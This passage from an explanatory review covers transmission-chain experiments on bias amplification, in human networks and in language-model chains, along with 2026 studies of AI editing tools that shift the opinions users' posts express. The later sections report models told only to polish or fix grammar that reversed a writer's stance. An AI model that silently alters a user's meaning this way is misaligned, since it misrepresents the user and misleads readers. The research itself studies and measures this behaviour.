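| 1 | No colour bonus, network | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| 1 | Colour bonus, alone | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| 1 | Colour bonus, network | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| 2 | Colour bonus, alone | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| 2 | Colour bonus, network | 56.7% | 63.0% |
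| 2 | Colour bonus, network with remedy | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| 3 | Colour bonus, alone | 52.7% | – |
| 3 | Colour bonus, network favouring biased voices | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| 3 | Colour bonus, same network with remedy | 54.0% | 59.9% |

Networks made people more accurate as well as more biased, because other people's votes reflected the dots as well as the voters' bias. *Bias amplification in experimental social networks is reduced by resampling* (Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, separates the questions on which the bonus colour was the right answer from those on which it was wrong. The network made people with a bonus more accurate only when that colour was right, raising their accuracy from 67% to 76.4%. When it was wrong, their accuracy went from 54.6% to 52.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. People without a bonus improved on both kinds of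 question.

### Why the bias grew, and where it probably stopped

Hardy and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people take other people's judgements at face value. If six of the previous eight people chose green, a participant treats that as evidence for green without considering that the six may have been biased. The participant then adds their own bias, and their vote becomes evidence for the next wave, so the same preference counts again at every step.

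The model can be written in terms of log-odds, a way of expressing probability in which zero means 50% and positive numbers mean more than 50%:

log-odds of choosing the favoured colour = *α* × (*k* − 4) + *γ* + *β*

Here *k* is how many of the previous eight people chose that colour, *α* is the weight given to each vote, *γ* is the evidence from the dots, and *β* is the person's own bias. The researchers estimated *α* at 0.232 in the networks and *β* at 0.268 for people working alone.

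That weight is quite low. It would be appropriate for votes that were right only 53% of the time, whereas people working alone were right about 61% of the time. The bias therefore grew even though participants were not especially gullible about one another's judgement. They also seem to have responded to the votes themselves rather than just to seeing a colour on the screen. When the votes were tied at four each, the software randomly selected which colour to display as the majority, and the selection had no detectable effect on people's answers.

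The published results combine all the waves, so they don't show whether the bias was still growing at the end. The model predicts that it levelled off. The shares below come from a simplified calculation that uses the two estimates above and the average vote in each wave, and leaves out the dots.

| Wave | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose favoured colour | 56.7% | 59.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 61.8% | 62.0% | 62.0% |

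Most of the growth happens by the third wave. The average for waves two to eight is 61.4%, close to the 61.8% that Hardy and colleagues observed, although a pooled average can't confirm the shape of the curve. They also estimated a larger personal bias of 0.371 for people in the networks. With that value, the shares still level off, but at about 66%.

The calculation is a version of the push-and-return recursion from the previous section. Near an even split, an extra percentage point in one wave's votes adds about 0.46 points to the next wave's. The other 0.54 is lost because people also rely on what they see. The amplification factor is therefore 1/0.54, or about 1.9. When the original bias is small, its size hardly affects this factor, which fits the prediction in Hardy, Thompson and colleagues' *Population-level amplification of perceptual bias* that social interaction can amplify even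 weak biases.

In the same model, the limit depends heavily on how much people listen to each other. Doubling everyone's personal bias would raise it from 62% to 72%, but doubling the weight they give to each vote would raise it to 80%.

The result also depended on every new wave receiving the colour bonus. If only the first wave had received it, the shift of 6.7 points would have fallen to about 3 in the second wave and 1.4 in the third, and soon disappeared. An AI text tool that people use repeatedly is more like the actual experiment, because it can add the same bias each time, while a single slanted article that people pass on is more like the version in which only the first wave is biased.

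### Showing people a more representative sample

If the bias grows because people see a slanted set of votes, correcting the set should slow the growth. Hardy and colleagues tried this with a method called resampling. After each wave, software used all of each person's answers to estimate how strongly they leaned towards green or blue. It then weighted each of their votes by the probability that an unbiased person would have voted that way, divided by the probability that this person would.

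For example, eight people might see a display that is impossible to judge, each leaning towards green strongly enough to choose it 70% of the time. The software gives each green vote a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. Each blue vote gets a larger weight of 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, because it goes against the voter's own leaning. If six people vote green and two vote blue, the green votes have a total weight of 4.3 and the blue votes 3.3. The software then draws eight votes at random in proportion to their weights, allowing repeats, so the next person sees an average of 4.5 green votes instead of six. All the votes shown are real votes from that person's own network, and the software can reweight them without being given the right answer.

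Experiment 2 tested this on 2,464 people, in networks where everyone received a bonus for the same colour. Ordinary networks raised the share of favoured choices from 54.0% to 56.7%. With resampling, the share was 54.5%, so the method removed about four-fifths of the increase. Accuracy was 62.1% with resampling and 63.0% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Among the votes that people saw, the share for their favoured colour fell from 56.4% to 50.8%.

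The ordinary networks amplified the bias less than before, from 4.0 to 6.7 points above an even split, a factor of 1.7. The basic result replicated, but the exact factor can't be assumed to hold in other settings.

In Experiment 3, which had 960 participants and two waves, the votes of more biased people were more likely to reach the next wave. This imitates a social network where people with strong views post the most. A single step raised the share of favoured choices from 52.7% to 57.6%, and resampling brought it down to 54.0%. A population can therefore shift without a long chain if the most biased people are also the most visible.

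Resampling would be less useful against a bias that an AI text tool added to everyone's writing. In these experiments, equal numbers of people had a bonus for green and for blue, so the researchers could assume that the average person was unbiased. Outside the laboratory, they suggest using the average of the whole population as the target. If one tool had made every post more favourable to AI in schools, that average would include the tool's bias, and resampling would preserve it. Correcting for it would require knowing what people had written before they used the tool.

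### Chains with feedback from the task

The dot experiments gave people no feedback on individual answers until the end. *Human biases limit cumulative innovation* (Thompson and Griffiths, 2021) examined whether a shared bias disappears when people can test their ideas and pass on the improvements. In the study, 1,250 people in chains of ten designed arrowheads for a virtual hunt. Each person briefly saw the previous person's arrowhead and redrew it from memory. Most then had four practice hunts to try variations and see how they scored.

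The researchers needed to know what people expected an arrowhead to look like, so 250 of the participants redrew the design without hunting. This is Bartlett's method with a shape instead of a story. In theory, such chains drift towards the learners' prior expectations, so the average drawing, about 103 pixels wide and 108 long, serves as an estimate of them.

The other 1,000 participants hunted in one of four environments, each with a different ideal arrowhead. The average score was 950 where the ideal was close to the shape people expected and 856 where it was furthest away. The other two environments averaged 934 and 883. The researchers found no significant further change in scores or shapes after the third person in a chain.

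The chains settled on a compromise between the shape people expect and the ideal one. Thompson and Griffiths proposed a model in which a chain ends up at *μ* + *b* × (*θ* − *μ*), where *μ* is the expected shape, *θ* is the ideal one, and *b* is the fraction of the distance from *μ* to *θ* that the chain covers. They estimated *b* at about a third. In the hardest environment, where the ideal arrowhead was 75 pixels wide and 75 long, this gives an average arrowhead about 94 pixels wide and 96 long.

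This qualifies the idea that evidence from the world protects people from a shared bias. Everyone received accurate feedback, which moved the chains in the right direction, but each person had only four tries and then passed on a result that the next person had to remember. With more practice or a written record of the best design, the chains would presumably have got closer.

### What these chains leave out

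Chain experiments remove outside information and rebuttal so that researchers can trace each change to its cause. A shift probably lasts longer under those conditions than in ordinary life, where someone who hears an alarming claim about a chemical might also see a news report, look the chemical up or talk to a friend who disagrees.

Participants in a chain also can't go back to the original source, though this may matter less than it seems. In later chain experiments on subjects including nuclear power and food additives, seeing the original information again did not reduce people's bias, but knowing more about the subject beforehand did. Moussaïd's participants knew almost nothing about triclosan at the start, whereas people usually know more about a political issue that has been argued about for years.

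Dot judgements are even further from politics. People's identities, parties and friendships don't depend on whether green dots outnumber blue ones, and answering one display doesn't commit them to anything. Hardy and colleagues warn that changing the votes people see may have less effect on beliefs tied to identity and experience. People may also stop taking judgements at face value when they know who is speaking and what that person wants. Readers can discount a post they know comes from a party activist, but it is harder for them to discount a slight change of tone made by an AI tool when they don't know the writer used one.

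Most participants also took part only once, for a few minutes, and nobody checked their opinions a week later. The 0.46 in the dot calculation describes how much of a shift passes from one group to the next, not how much one person retains. In all of these experiments, the bias came from the people in the chain. Testing the effect of bias added by software requires putting language models into the chain.

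## Experiments in which language models pass text along a chain

A language model can take a person's place in a transmission chain if it receives an instruction along with each text. Acerbi and Stubbersfield adapted the method from human experiments in 2023. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reports that Acerbi and Stubbersfield's chains showed several biases also found in people. The chains tended to favour gender stereotypes and information about threats and social life, and often kept negative information over positive, much as the triclosan conversations did.

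### Six models and 1,800 chains

Perez and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 20 texts written by people (ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments). They tested six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral. In some chains the model rephrased the text without changing its meaning, in others it wrote a new text inspired by the old one, and in the rest it continued the text. Each chain had 50 steps, and the researchers ran every combination of model, text and task five times.

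One starting text was a furious comment ending a friendship with somebody who had sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased the comment 50 times, it still ended the friendship but was shorter and calmer. When the instruction was to "take inspiration" from the text, the result after 50 rounds was advice on forming genuine connections. When the instruction was to continue the text, the result was a tribute to a dead friend.

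Software scored every text on four properties: toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity (the emotional tone of the words), difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader needs) and length. To measure the pull of a chain, the researchers plotted each text's final score against its starting score and fitted a straight line:

final score = *I* + *s* × starting score

If the slope *s* is 1, the final scores differ as much as the starting scores did. If it is 0, the final score doesn't depend on the starting score. The attractor is the score at which the starting and final scores on the line are equal, which is *I*/(1 − *s*), where *I* is the intercept. Its strength is 1 − *s*.

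Suppose positivity is scored from −1 to 1 and, to use invented numbers, *I* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.5. The attractor is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Over 50 steps, a gloomy text would move from −0.6 to −0.1, halfway to the attractor, and another 50 steps would take it to 0.15. This is the same push-and-return recursion as before, with 50 steps treated as one.

A strength of 0.5 therefore describes a weak pull at any single step. If all the steps are alike, each one leaves 0.5^(1/50), or 98.6%, of the remaining distance and closes about 1.4%. The table converts other strengths in the same way.

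| Strength over 50 steps | Pull per step | Distance covered after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 8.8% | 37% |

Few posts go through more than a handful of AI edits, so the last column is probably the best guide to what happens to a single text.

### What pulled hardest

The pull was weakest when the models rephrased text and strongest when they continued it, with a difference in strength of somewhere between 0.22 and 0.42. In further chains, Llama 3 8B had to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again produced a stronger pull, except on length. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell to almost zero within a few steps. But when the models only rephrased, the task closest to polishing a post, the spread of positive and negative texts remained much the same after 50 steps.

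A model's first outputs sometimes poorly predicted its outputs later in the chain. In the inspiration task, Mistral 7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's. When Perez and colleagues alternated the two models in one chain, the attractor usually lay between those of the separate models.

All 72 combinations of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but the definition requires only a slope between −1 and 1. Final scores scattered at random would give a slope near zero, and so a strength near 1, even though the texts had not converged. A straight-line fit also gives only one attractor, even when the scores split into two clusters, as positivity did with both Llama models. That attractor can fall between the clusters, where there are few texts. If the scores measured opinions, a chain that sent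 people to opposite extremes could therefore look like one that drew them to the centre.

None of the four properties is a political opinion. A post celebrating the defeat of an abortion ban can be as positive, polite and long as one celebrating its passage. The chains show that models have consistent preferences about tone and style, but a model could have these with or without a bias toward one political side. The models tested are long out of date, so the method is now more useful than the specific values they produced.

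### How much depends on the instruction

The wording of an instruction can create an effect that researchers attribute to the model. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of experiments that use groups of language models to simulate society, tested this by rerunning several such experiments. One was a telephone game by Liu and others (2025), similar to Perez's, in which GPT-3.5 passed 20 texts along chains of 15. The original instruction was to transmit each message "as accurately as possible".

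Without those words, the messages lost their original meaning faster, so the instruction had been reducing the distortion rather than causing it. The reported difference is 0.011 on a scale where 1 indicates identical meaning. If that is the difference per step, as the description suggests, it adds up to about 0.16 over a whole chain.

A third version told the model to be "as inaccurate as possible". The paper reports no statistically significant difference between this version and the one that didn't mention accuracy. But the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.079), so it is poor evidence that the two were alike.

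In another rerun, researchers tested a fake-news simulation whose models had been instructed to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. When they deleted that instruction, the share of simulated people who believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%, so the instruction had produced much of the effect. Instructions can inflate or hide a result, and researchers can tell which only by rerunning the experiment without them.

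In Perez's rephrasing task, the models were also told not to change the meaning, which may partly explain the task's weak pull. A button labelled "Improve my post" gives a model more freedom and could have a stronger pull, depending on the company's instructions to the model.

*The PIMMUR Principles* also criticises Perez's chains because the models only reword each message and have no memory in which to absorb it as a person would. This is a good reason not to treat the chains as a simulation of how people spread rumours. It matters less for AI text tools, which often process each text with no memory of earlier ones. The paper exempts studies of how groups of AI systems themselves behave.

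### Repeated rewording and relaying

Language models that repeatedly paraphrase a text seem to run out of new wordings quickly. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had several models paraphrase human-written texts 15 times in a row. Although each text could have taken a huge number of forms, the paraphrases settled into alternating between two small groups of similar wordings, so the third version resembled the first, the fourth resembled the second, and so on. Switching instructions or models partway through disrupted the cycle only slightly. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes evidence of similar convergence when language models repeatedly rewrite computer code.

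Summarising is riskier for the content because the model has to choose what to leave out. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) built 100-step chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash, a much more recent model than Perez's. They told the model at every step to share the important parts of the information with the next AI agent, and they ran 100 chains for each starting text.

One text, a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries, shrank to about 50 words and kept only about nine of the 26 details that the researchers tracked. Hedges were among the first things to disappear, with half the chains losing phrases such as "likely to increase" at the first step.

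Nearly all the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text barely changed. Assuming equal steps can therefore be badly wrong. Spreading the same total loss evenly over 100 steps would mean losing about 1.1% per step, which would leave 21 details after 20 steps instead of about nine. A few passes through a summarising tool can thus change a text far more than would be expected from the long-run strength of an attractor.

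Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested ten versions of a short text on artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of certainty. After 100 steps they were all around 4.4, within 0.6 points of each other. The gap between the more tentative half and the more certain half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.08 and a strength of 0.92.

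The chains mostly homogenised the texts, making tentative ones firmer and confident ones softer. This would still shift the average confidence unless the starting texts were already centred on 4.4. If most people write about an issue with great confidence, chains like these would make the whole discussion sound less sure.

### Arguments on two political issues

The same researchers tested whether one side of a political argument survives better than the other. They wrote one text about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes and another about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each text contained one strong and one weak argument for each side.

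After 100 steps, 19% of the content of the arguments in favour remained, compared with 20% for those against. This is evidence against a large directional bias, at least for one model on two issues. The strength of an argument mattered more, as 25% of the content of strong arguments survived, compared with 14% for weak ones. But the researchers had balanced the strength of the two sides. On an issue where one side has the more familiar arguments, the same tendency to keep strong arguments could shift the text towards that side.

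The researchers then asked about 200 people to read either the original text about the speaker or a version that had been through the chain. Ratings of how fairly the text presented both sides were 6.5 out of 7 for the original and 4.5 for the later version. Readers of the later version were also less confident in their own position and considered safety more important. But their average support for hosting the speaker was 4.71, compared with 4.84 for readers of the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

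The opinions people expressed may have differed from the ones they held, but the experiment was too small to rule out the kind of shift that worries people about AI text tools. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.55 points to a rise of about 0.27, equivalent to a fall of 9 points to a rise of 4 or 5 on a 100-point scale.

The final step of a chain can also change a text's tone more than all the earlier steps together. Ghafouri and Ferrara put an anxious post about a career change through 100 steps between models, and 96% of the resulting texts still expressed anxiety. When they then told the model to share the text with a human reader instead of another model, only 27% of the rewritten texts expressed anxiety, and more than half expressed hope.

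### Following a stance from writer to reader

The arguments that survive a chain are only indirect evidence of which side a text takes. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) measured the side directly in a two-step chain. (This is a different team from the one whose telephone game was rerun above.) One model received a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", with one of five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and wrote an argument for that stance. A second copy of the model read the argument and picked the stance it seemed to express. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each stance on each of 112 propositions.

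None of the nine models tested passed on the original stance more than 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 passed it on 59% of the time, with large differences between stances.

| Stance given to GPT-5.4 | How often the second copy recovered it |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

The largest source of error was extremity distortion, in which moderate stances became strong ones on the same side. Some errors did shift stances in a particular direction. On the proposition that people should abandon the use of AI, GPT-5.4 sometimes changed "agree" to "disagree" or even "disagree strongly".

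Two steps are too few to show whether the shift compounds, but the table allows a rough projection. Suppose each recovered stance became the starting stance for another round. Strong stances would hardly change. About 30% of neutral stances would leave the middle each round, so about 17% would still be neutral after five rounds, ignoring any that drifted back. The chain would have an attractor at each end of the scale, like the beliefs about the Moon in Henrich and Boyd's simulation.

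That projection probably exaggerates the effect of an editing tool. Each round keeps only a one- or two-word label, whereas a real draft contains the writer's own reasons and reservations. The labels also cause some of the errors, since a competent argument for "agree" can easily read like an argument for "agree strongly". In an exploratory test on one proposition, people read the arguments in place of the second model, and the results suggested that both the writing and the reading contributed to the errors.

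Some of the errors were also avoidable. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to check its argument against the intended stance, told the second copy to check its answer against the argument, and let the model reason for longer, the share of stances that survived rose to 77.5%. Extremity distortion was still the most common error, making up more than half of those that remained.

One set of chains moved texts towards moderate certainty and another moved stances towards the extremes, but the tasks were very different. In the first, Gemini was condensing information for another AI agent, and in the second, GPT-5.4 was arguing a case. How a model shifts text apparently depends on the task, so researchers need to measure the shift for the particular thing a tool does.

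### People in the chain

In ordinary use, text passes through people as well as models. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and GPT-4 Turbo wrote short stories in chains. One participant planned the story and the next wrote it. Then, in each of two rounds, one participant reviewed the draft and another revised it. Some chains used only people, some used only the model, and in the rest people took one role and the model took all the others. The experiment involved 333 people and 427 stories.

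The researchers measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt. All-human chains scored 0.53 and all-AI chains 0.19, although readers rated the AI stories as more creative. How much a human link helped depended on its role. Final stories scored 0.40 when people revised, 0.36 when they planned and 0.28 when they wrote the first draft. When people only reviewed, the score was 0.21, statistically indistinguishable from the all-AI score.

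Later AI steps removed some of the diversity that people had added. Drafts by people were about 0.18 more diverse than drafts by the model. Over two rounds of AI review and revision, the diversity of the human-written stories fell by 0.076 while that of the all-AI stories rose by 0.024, so the lead shrank to about 0.08, a loss of roughly a third per round. More of the contribution from human-written plans survived, probably because the model kept most of the plot and changed the wording.

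People more often cut or transformed parts of a story, while the model mostly paraphrased and elaborated on what was already there. Stories in the all-human chains grew more alike with each revision, so people did not always increase variety.

These results concern the variety of stories, and participants were told to be creative, unlike people posting about a tariff. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model. But the pattern fits the mathematics of mixed chains, in which the last editor matters more when the edits are larger. In the earlier example, people pull a message gently towards 50 and a tool pulls it towards 70. If they strictly alternated, the score would settle at about 64 after each of the tool's edits and 63 after each person's, so it would hardly matter who went last. In the story experiment, the human revisers made large changes, and it mattered a great deal who went last.

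How much a person in the chain protects against an AI tool's bias therefore depends on what they do with the text. Someone who rewrites an AI-polished post in their own words is like the reviser, while someone who asks the tool for another version is like the reviewer, whose comments the model did not have to follow.

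## Measurements of how AI tools change an opinion in a single use

In 2026, two teams measured how a single use of an AI text tool changes the opinion a text expresses, by comparing what people wrote with a language model's version. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted writers sounded more extreme, whichever side they were on. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that edited posts moved towards one side.

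### How AI-assisted writers come across

In their main study, Röttger and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write about three political propositions each, from a pool of 100 with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing ones. For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produced a paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated all the paragraphs without any indication that AI had written some of them.

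Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually very lightly. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, even though they had already written one. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. The main analysis left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, so it covers text that people might have published.

With AI, writers seemed to readers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry. AI also made readers' impressions less accurate when researchers compared them with what writers had reported about themselves. This is evidence against the harmless explanation that people tend to undersell their views and AI restores what they meant.

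The distortion shrank as writers supplied more text. The table gives the average size of the shift across 20 traits, in either direction.

| What the model received | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Agreement rating only | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| Full paragraph, with a request to "improve" it | 6.0 |
| Full paragraph, with a request to "rewrite" it | 4.8 |

The 4.5-point figure for extremity combines all of these inputs, so it probably overstates the shift when a tool polishes a finished post. In a later study that used only bullet points, the extremity shift was 7.4 points. If bullet points had the same effect in the main study, the other inputs must have averaged about 3 points.

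AI also made writers seem more alike, with the standard deviation of the confidence ratings falling from 24.1 to 20.5. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained 18.3 points, while those who already sounded confident gained 2.6. The fall in the standard deviation is better evidence, because some of the difference in gains may be regression to the mean. A paragraph that its readers happened to underrate would tend to have a higher-rated AI counterpart anyway.

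The three companies' models had similar average distortions of 8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points. All three significantly shifted 18 of the 20 traits in the same direction, so these shifts would not cancel out if people used different companies' tools. Shifts in extremity, however, may cancel out between supporters and opponents of an issue, because the two groups move in opposite directions.

### Which side the edits favour

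Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine models on 13 contested topics. For some topics the models turned a one-sentence argument into a social media post, and for others they improved a real post from Twitter. The researchers always instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Five software classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers averaged the scores, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers.

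Some edits changed which side the classifiers assigned to a text. The table shows the calculated effect of those reversals on a collection of texts that began with 50% in favour. It compares Gemma 3 12B, a small model that anyone can download, with GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study.

| Topic | Task | In favour after Gemma 3 12B | In favour after GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
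| Feminism | Improve a post | 80% | 59% |
| Acknowledging climate change | Improve a post | 75% | 57% |
| Abortion | Improve a post | 57% | 52% |
| Hillary Clinton | Improve a post | 55% | 51% |
| Donald Trump | Improve a post | 50% | 50% |
| Atheism | Improve a post | 41% | 51% |
| Gun control | Draft from an argument | 66% | 60% |
| Nuclear energy | Draft from an argument | 63% | 55% |
| Marijuana legalisation | Draft from an argument | 62% | 57% |
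| Minimum wage | Draft from an argument | 54% | 53% |
| Cloning | Draft from an argument | 53% | 50% |
| School uniforms | Draft from an argument | 51% | 50% |
| Death penalty | Draft from an argument | 39% | 45% |

The researchers left these reversals out of their main estimates because they thought people would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicted their own view. The pattern was similar among the texts that stayed on their original side. Gemma 3 12B moved Twitter posts significantly towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The other models mostly did the same, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant bias.

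A model's stated opinion only roughly predicts how it will edit. The team asked the models to write a statement about each topic, scored the statements and compared the scores with the editing bias. The correlation was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in bias. On atheism, models whose statements were favorable tended to edit posts against it.

Tone may explain part of this. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, raises the possibility that a preference for positive wording could turn an argument against something into an argument for it. That would fit both a model that shifts posts in favour of Clinton and Trump alike and the exception for atheism. Many of the posts labelled as opposing atheism are religious messages, which sound more devout when a model makes them more uplifting. On the death penalty, the side in favour sounds harsher.

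Chen and Chen tested how much of a writer's tone survives AI polishing by training software to judge messages as a reader would, then running it on polished versions. After Llama 3.1 8B, one of the nine models in the opinion study, polished a set of comments, the software kept only 42% of its ability to rank them by hostility, but it could still tell positive messages from negative ones as well as before. If opponents of feminism write angrier posts than its supporters do, removing the anger would weaken the opponents' posts more. A tool could then be biased towards one side of an issue without favouring either side's arguments. But tone probably doesn't explain all of the bias, since it isn't obvious why making a post more cheerful would favour gun control.

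### Why the two findings can both be true

Suppose a tool moves supporters' posts from 70 to 79 on a 100-point scale and leaves opponents' posts at 30. With equal numbers on each side, the average rises by 4.5 points, which is a directional bias. The average distance from the scale's midpoint also rises by 4.5 points, so the tool has an extremity distortion too.

Each team's design tends to average out the effect the other team found. Röttger and colleagues pooled 100 propositions, so a push towards some and away from others would largely cancel out in the overall figure. Tsirtsis and colleagues averaged over balanced samples of supporters and opponents, so an equal push towards more extreme views on both sides would average to zero. The studies also used different tasks and models, but their findings don't contradict each other.

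A directional bias of 4.5 points moves the average opinion expressed in posts by the full 4.5 points. If 60% of people are in favour, an extremity distortion of the same size moves it by only 0.9 points (0.6 × 4.5 − 0.4 × 4.5), because the shifts on the two sides partly cancel. Extremity distortion is therefore less likely to cause opinion drift, though it could still make the two sides seem further apart than they are.

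### Opinion or clarity

Both sets of scores could partly reflect clearer writing rather than a changed opinion. The classifiers in the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues measure how closely a text resembles typical texts on each side, not how strongly the writer feels. In one of their examples, a Clinton supporter jokes about getting too many emails from her campaign but promises to vote for her anyway. The edited post keeps the joke and expresses slightly more enthusiasm for voting, but its score rises from 0.72 to 0.98, probably just because the new wording is easier to classify.

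Other changes are obvious. Llama 3.1 8B turned a post calling abortion murder into one with a pro-choice hashtag. Another model turned a sarcastic post by someone who thought climate change was a hoax into a sincere call for climate action.

Greater clarity alone also can't explain a directional bias, because making posts easier to classify would move supporters' scores towards 1 and opponents' towards 0, with little effect on the average. As a further check, the researchers told Gemma 3 12B to support conservative or liberal views. Its bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the instructions became more conservative, which is what should happen if the scores track opinion.

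The exact numbers in the table of topics are less reliable. The classifiers correctly labelled about 87% of the human-written posts and 90% of the arguments, and the sample included only texts they had labelled correctly. Some of the apparent reversals are therefore likely to be scoring errors on the edited version. These errors would cancel out in the table unless they affected one side more than the other.

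Human ratings have a similar weakness, because a reader who can't tell where a muddled paragraph stands will probably choose a rating near the middle. A clearer paragraph can therefore seem more extreme without making a stronger claim. In Röttger and colleagues' data, writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem clearer (a correlation of 0.52) and more confident (0.60). This may not matter much for the question of drift, since readers react to the impression they get, wherever it comes from. In later studies, the team found that more heavily distorted paragraphs were also more persuasive.

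Readers could in principle learn to discount a shift that affected everyone equally. Chen and Chen found that this works only partly for hostility. Software retrained on polished messages recovered 39% of its lost ability to judge hostility, because polishing had made messages with very different levels of hostility nearly identical. A language model that was told a message had been polished, and asked to judge the original writer, recovered only 6% of the loss. The study tested only software, and people might do better if they knew which posts AI had edited.

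Automated checks of meaning are weaker evidence than either kind of opinion score. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. The rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 is identical, and he concluded that the models had mainly changed style rather than content. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same similarity software on essays about self-driving cars but concluded that AI editing had changed their meaning.

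Software of this kind summarises a whole text as a list of numbers, so its scores can miss a small change that reverses the argument. In one of the essays, a student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku was told to correct only the grammar, but its version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

Asking a language model whether an edit has changed a text's meaning is also unreliable. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "some" with "all" or "roughly" with "exactly". Four models then judged whether the altered passage kept the original meaning. They wrongly approved it 23 to 60 percentage points more often when another model had also reworded the surrounding sentences. Rewording seems to hide changes in meaning, which is a problem for anyone who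 uses a model to check AI edits. Models can also see a difference where the meaning is the same. According to *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), rewrites that preserve the meaning of a political statement can still alter a model's judgement of its stance.

### One line in X's instructions

X has published the instructions it gives Grok for the "Explain this post" feature, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could run the feature themselves. They had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times each, with three claims per explanation. GPT-5.4 then labelled all 1,170 claims as in favour of abortion, against it or neutral.

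For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one.

They then removed each of the four guidelines in the instructions in turn. One was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about unpopular views). That guideline accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, with a 95% interval from 11 to 28. The remaining bias was not statistically significant.

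The posts date from 2016 and cover only one topic. The pro-life posts may have been easier to support with facts, and GPT-5.4 may have made mistakes as the judge. But the posts and the judge were the same with and without the guideline, so neither problem can easily explain the 20-point difference.

The result suggests that biases in different tools can sometimes cancel. Models that polish posts about abortion tend to make them more favourable to it, while X's feature leaned against it. A platform that offered both could end up with little overall slant on that issue, but only by chance. The audit also shows that a company can easily create or remove a bias for everyone who uses a feature.

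### Attempts to reduce the shift

Röttger and colleagues repeated their experiment with 669 new writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a message about the effects of AI before editing and again before choosing a version. One version of the message warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, which most writers had said they didn't want. None of the messages significantly changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it, though with roughly 500 choices in each group, the study could have missed a change of about six percentage points. The warnings were also general, and showing writers how far their own paragraph had moved might work better.

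Instructing the model did not work much better. In a further study with 769 writers, the team added 113 words explaining the problem and asking the model not to distort the writer's stance. The extremity shift fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, but this drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Van Nuenen found that asking models to preserve the author's voice reduced their changes in style by 32% but did not alter the direction of those changes. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model rewrote pieces of advice with instructions to keep the original verdict and stance. Only 36.5% of them kept the same persona, and about a third of the gloomy "Doomer" responses changed to the comforting "Healer" persona.

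One line asking Grok to challenge mainstream narratives produced most of its slant, while a 113-word request not to distort anything couldn't reliably remove a distortion. The first request specified what to add, but the second could work only if the model could detect the distortion in its own text.

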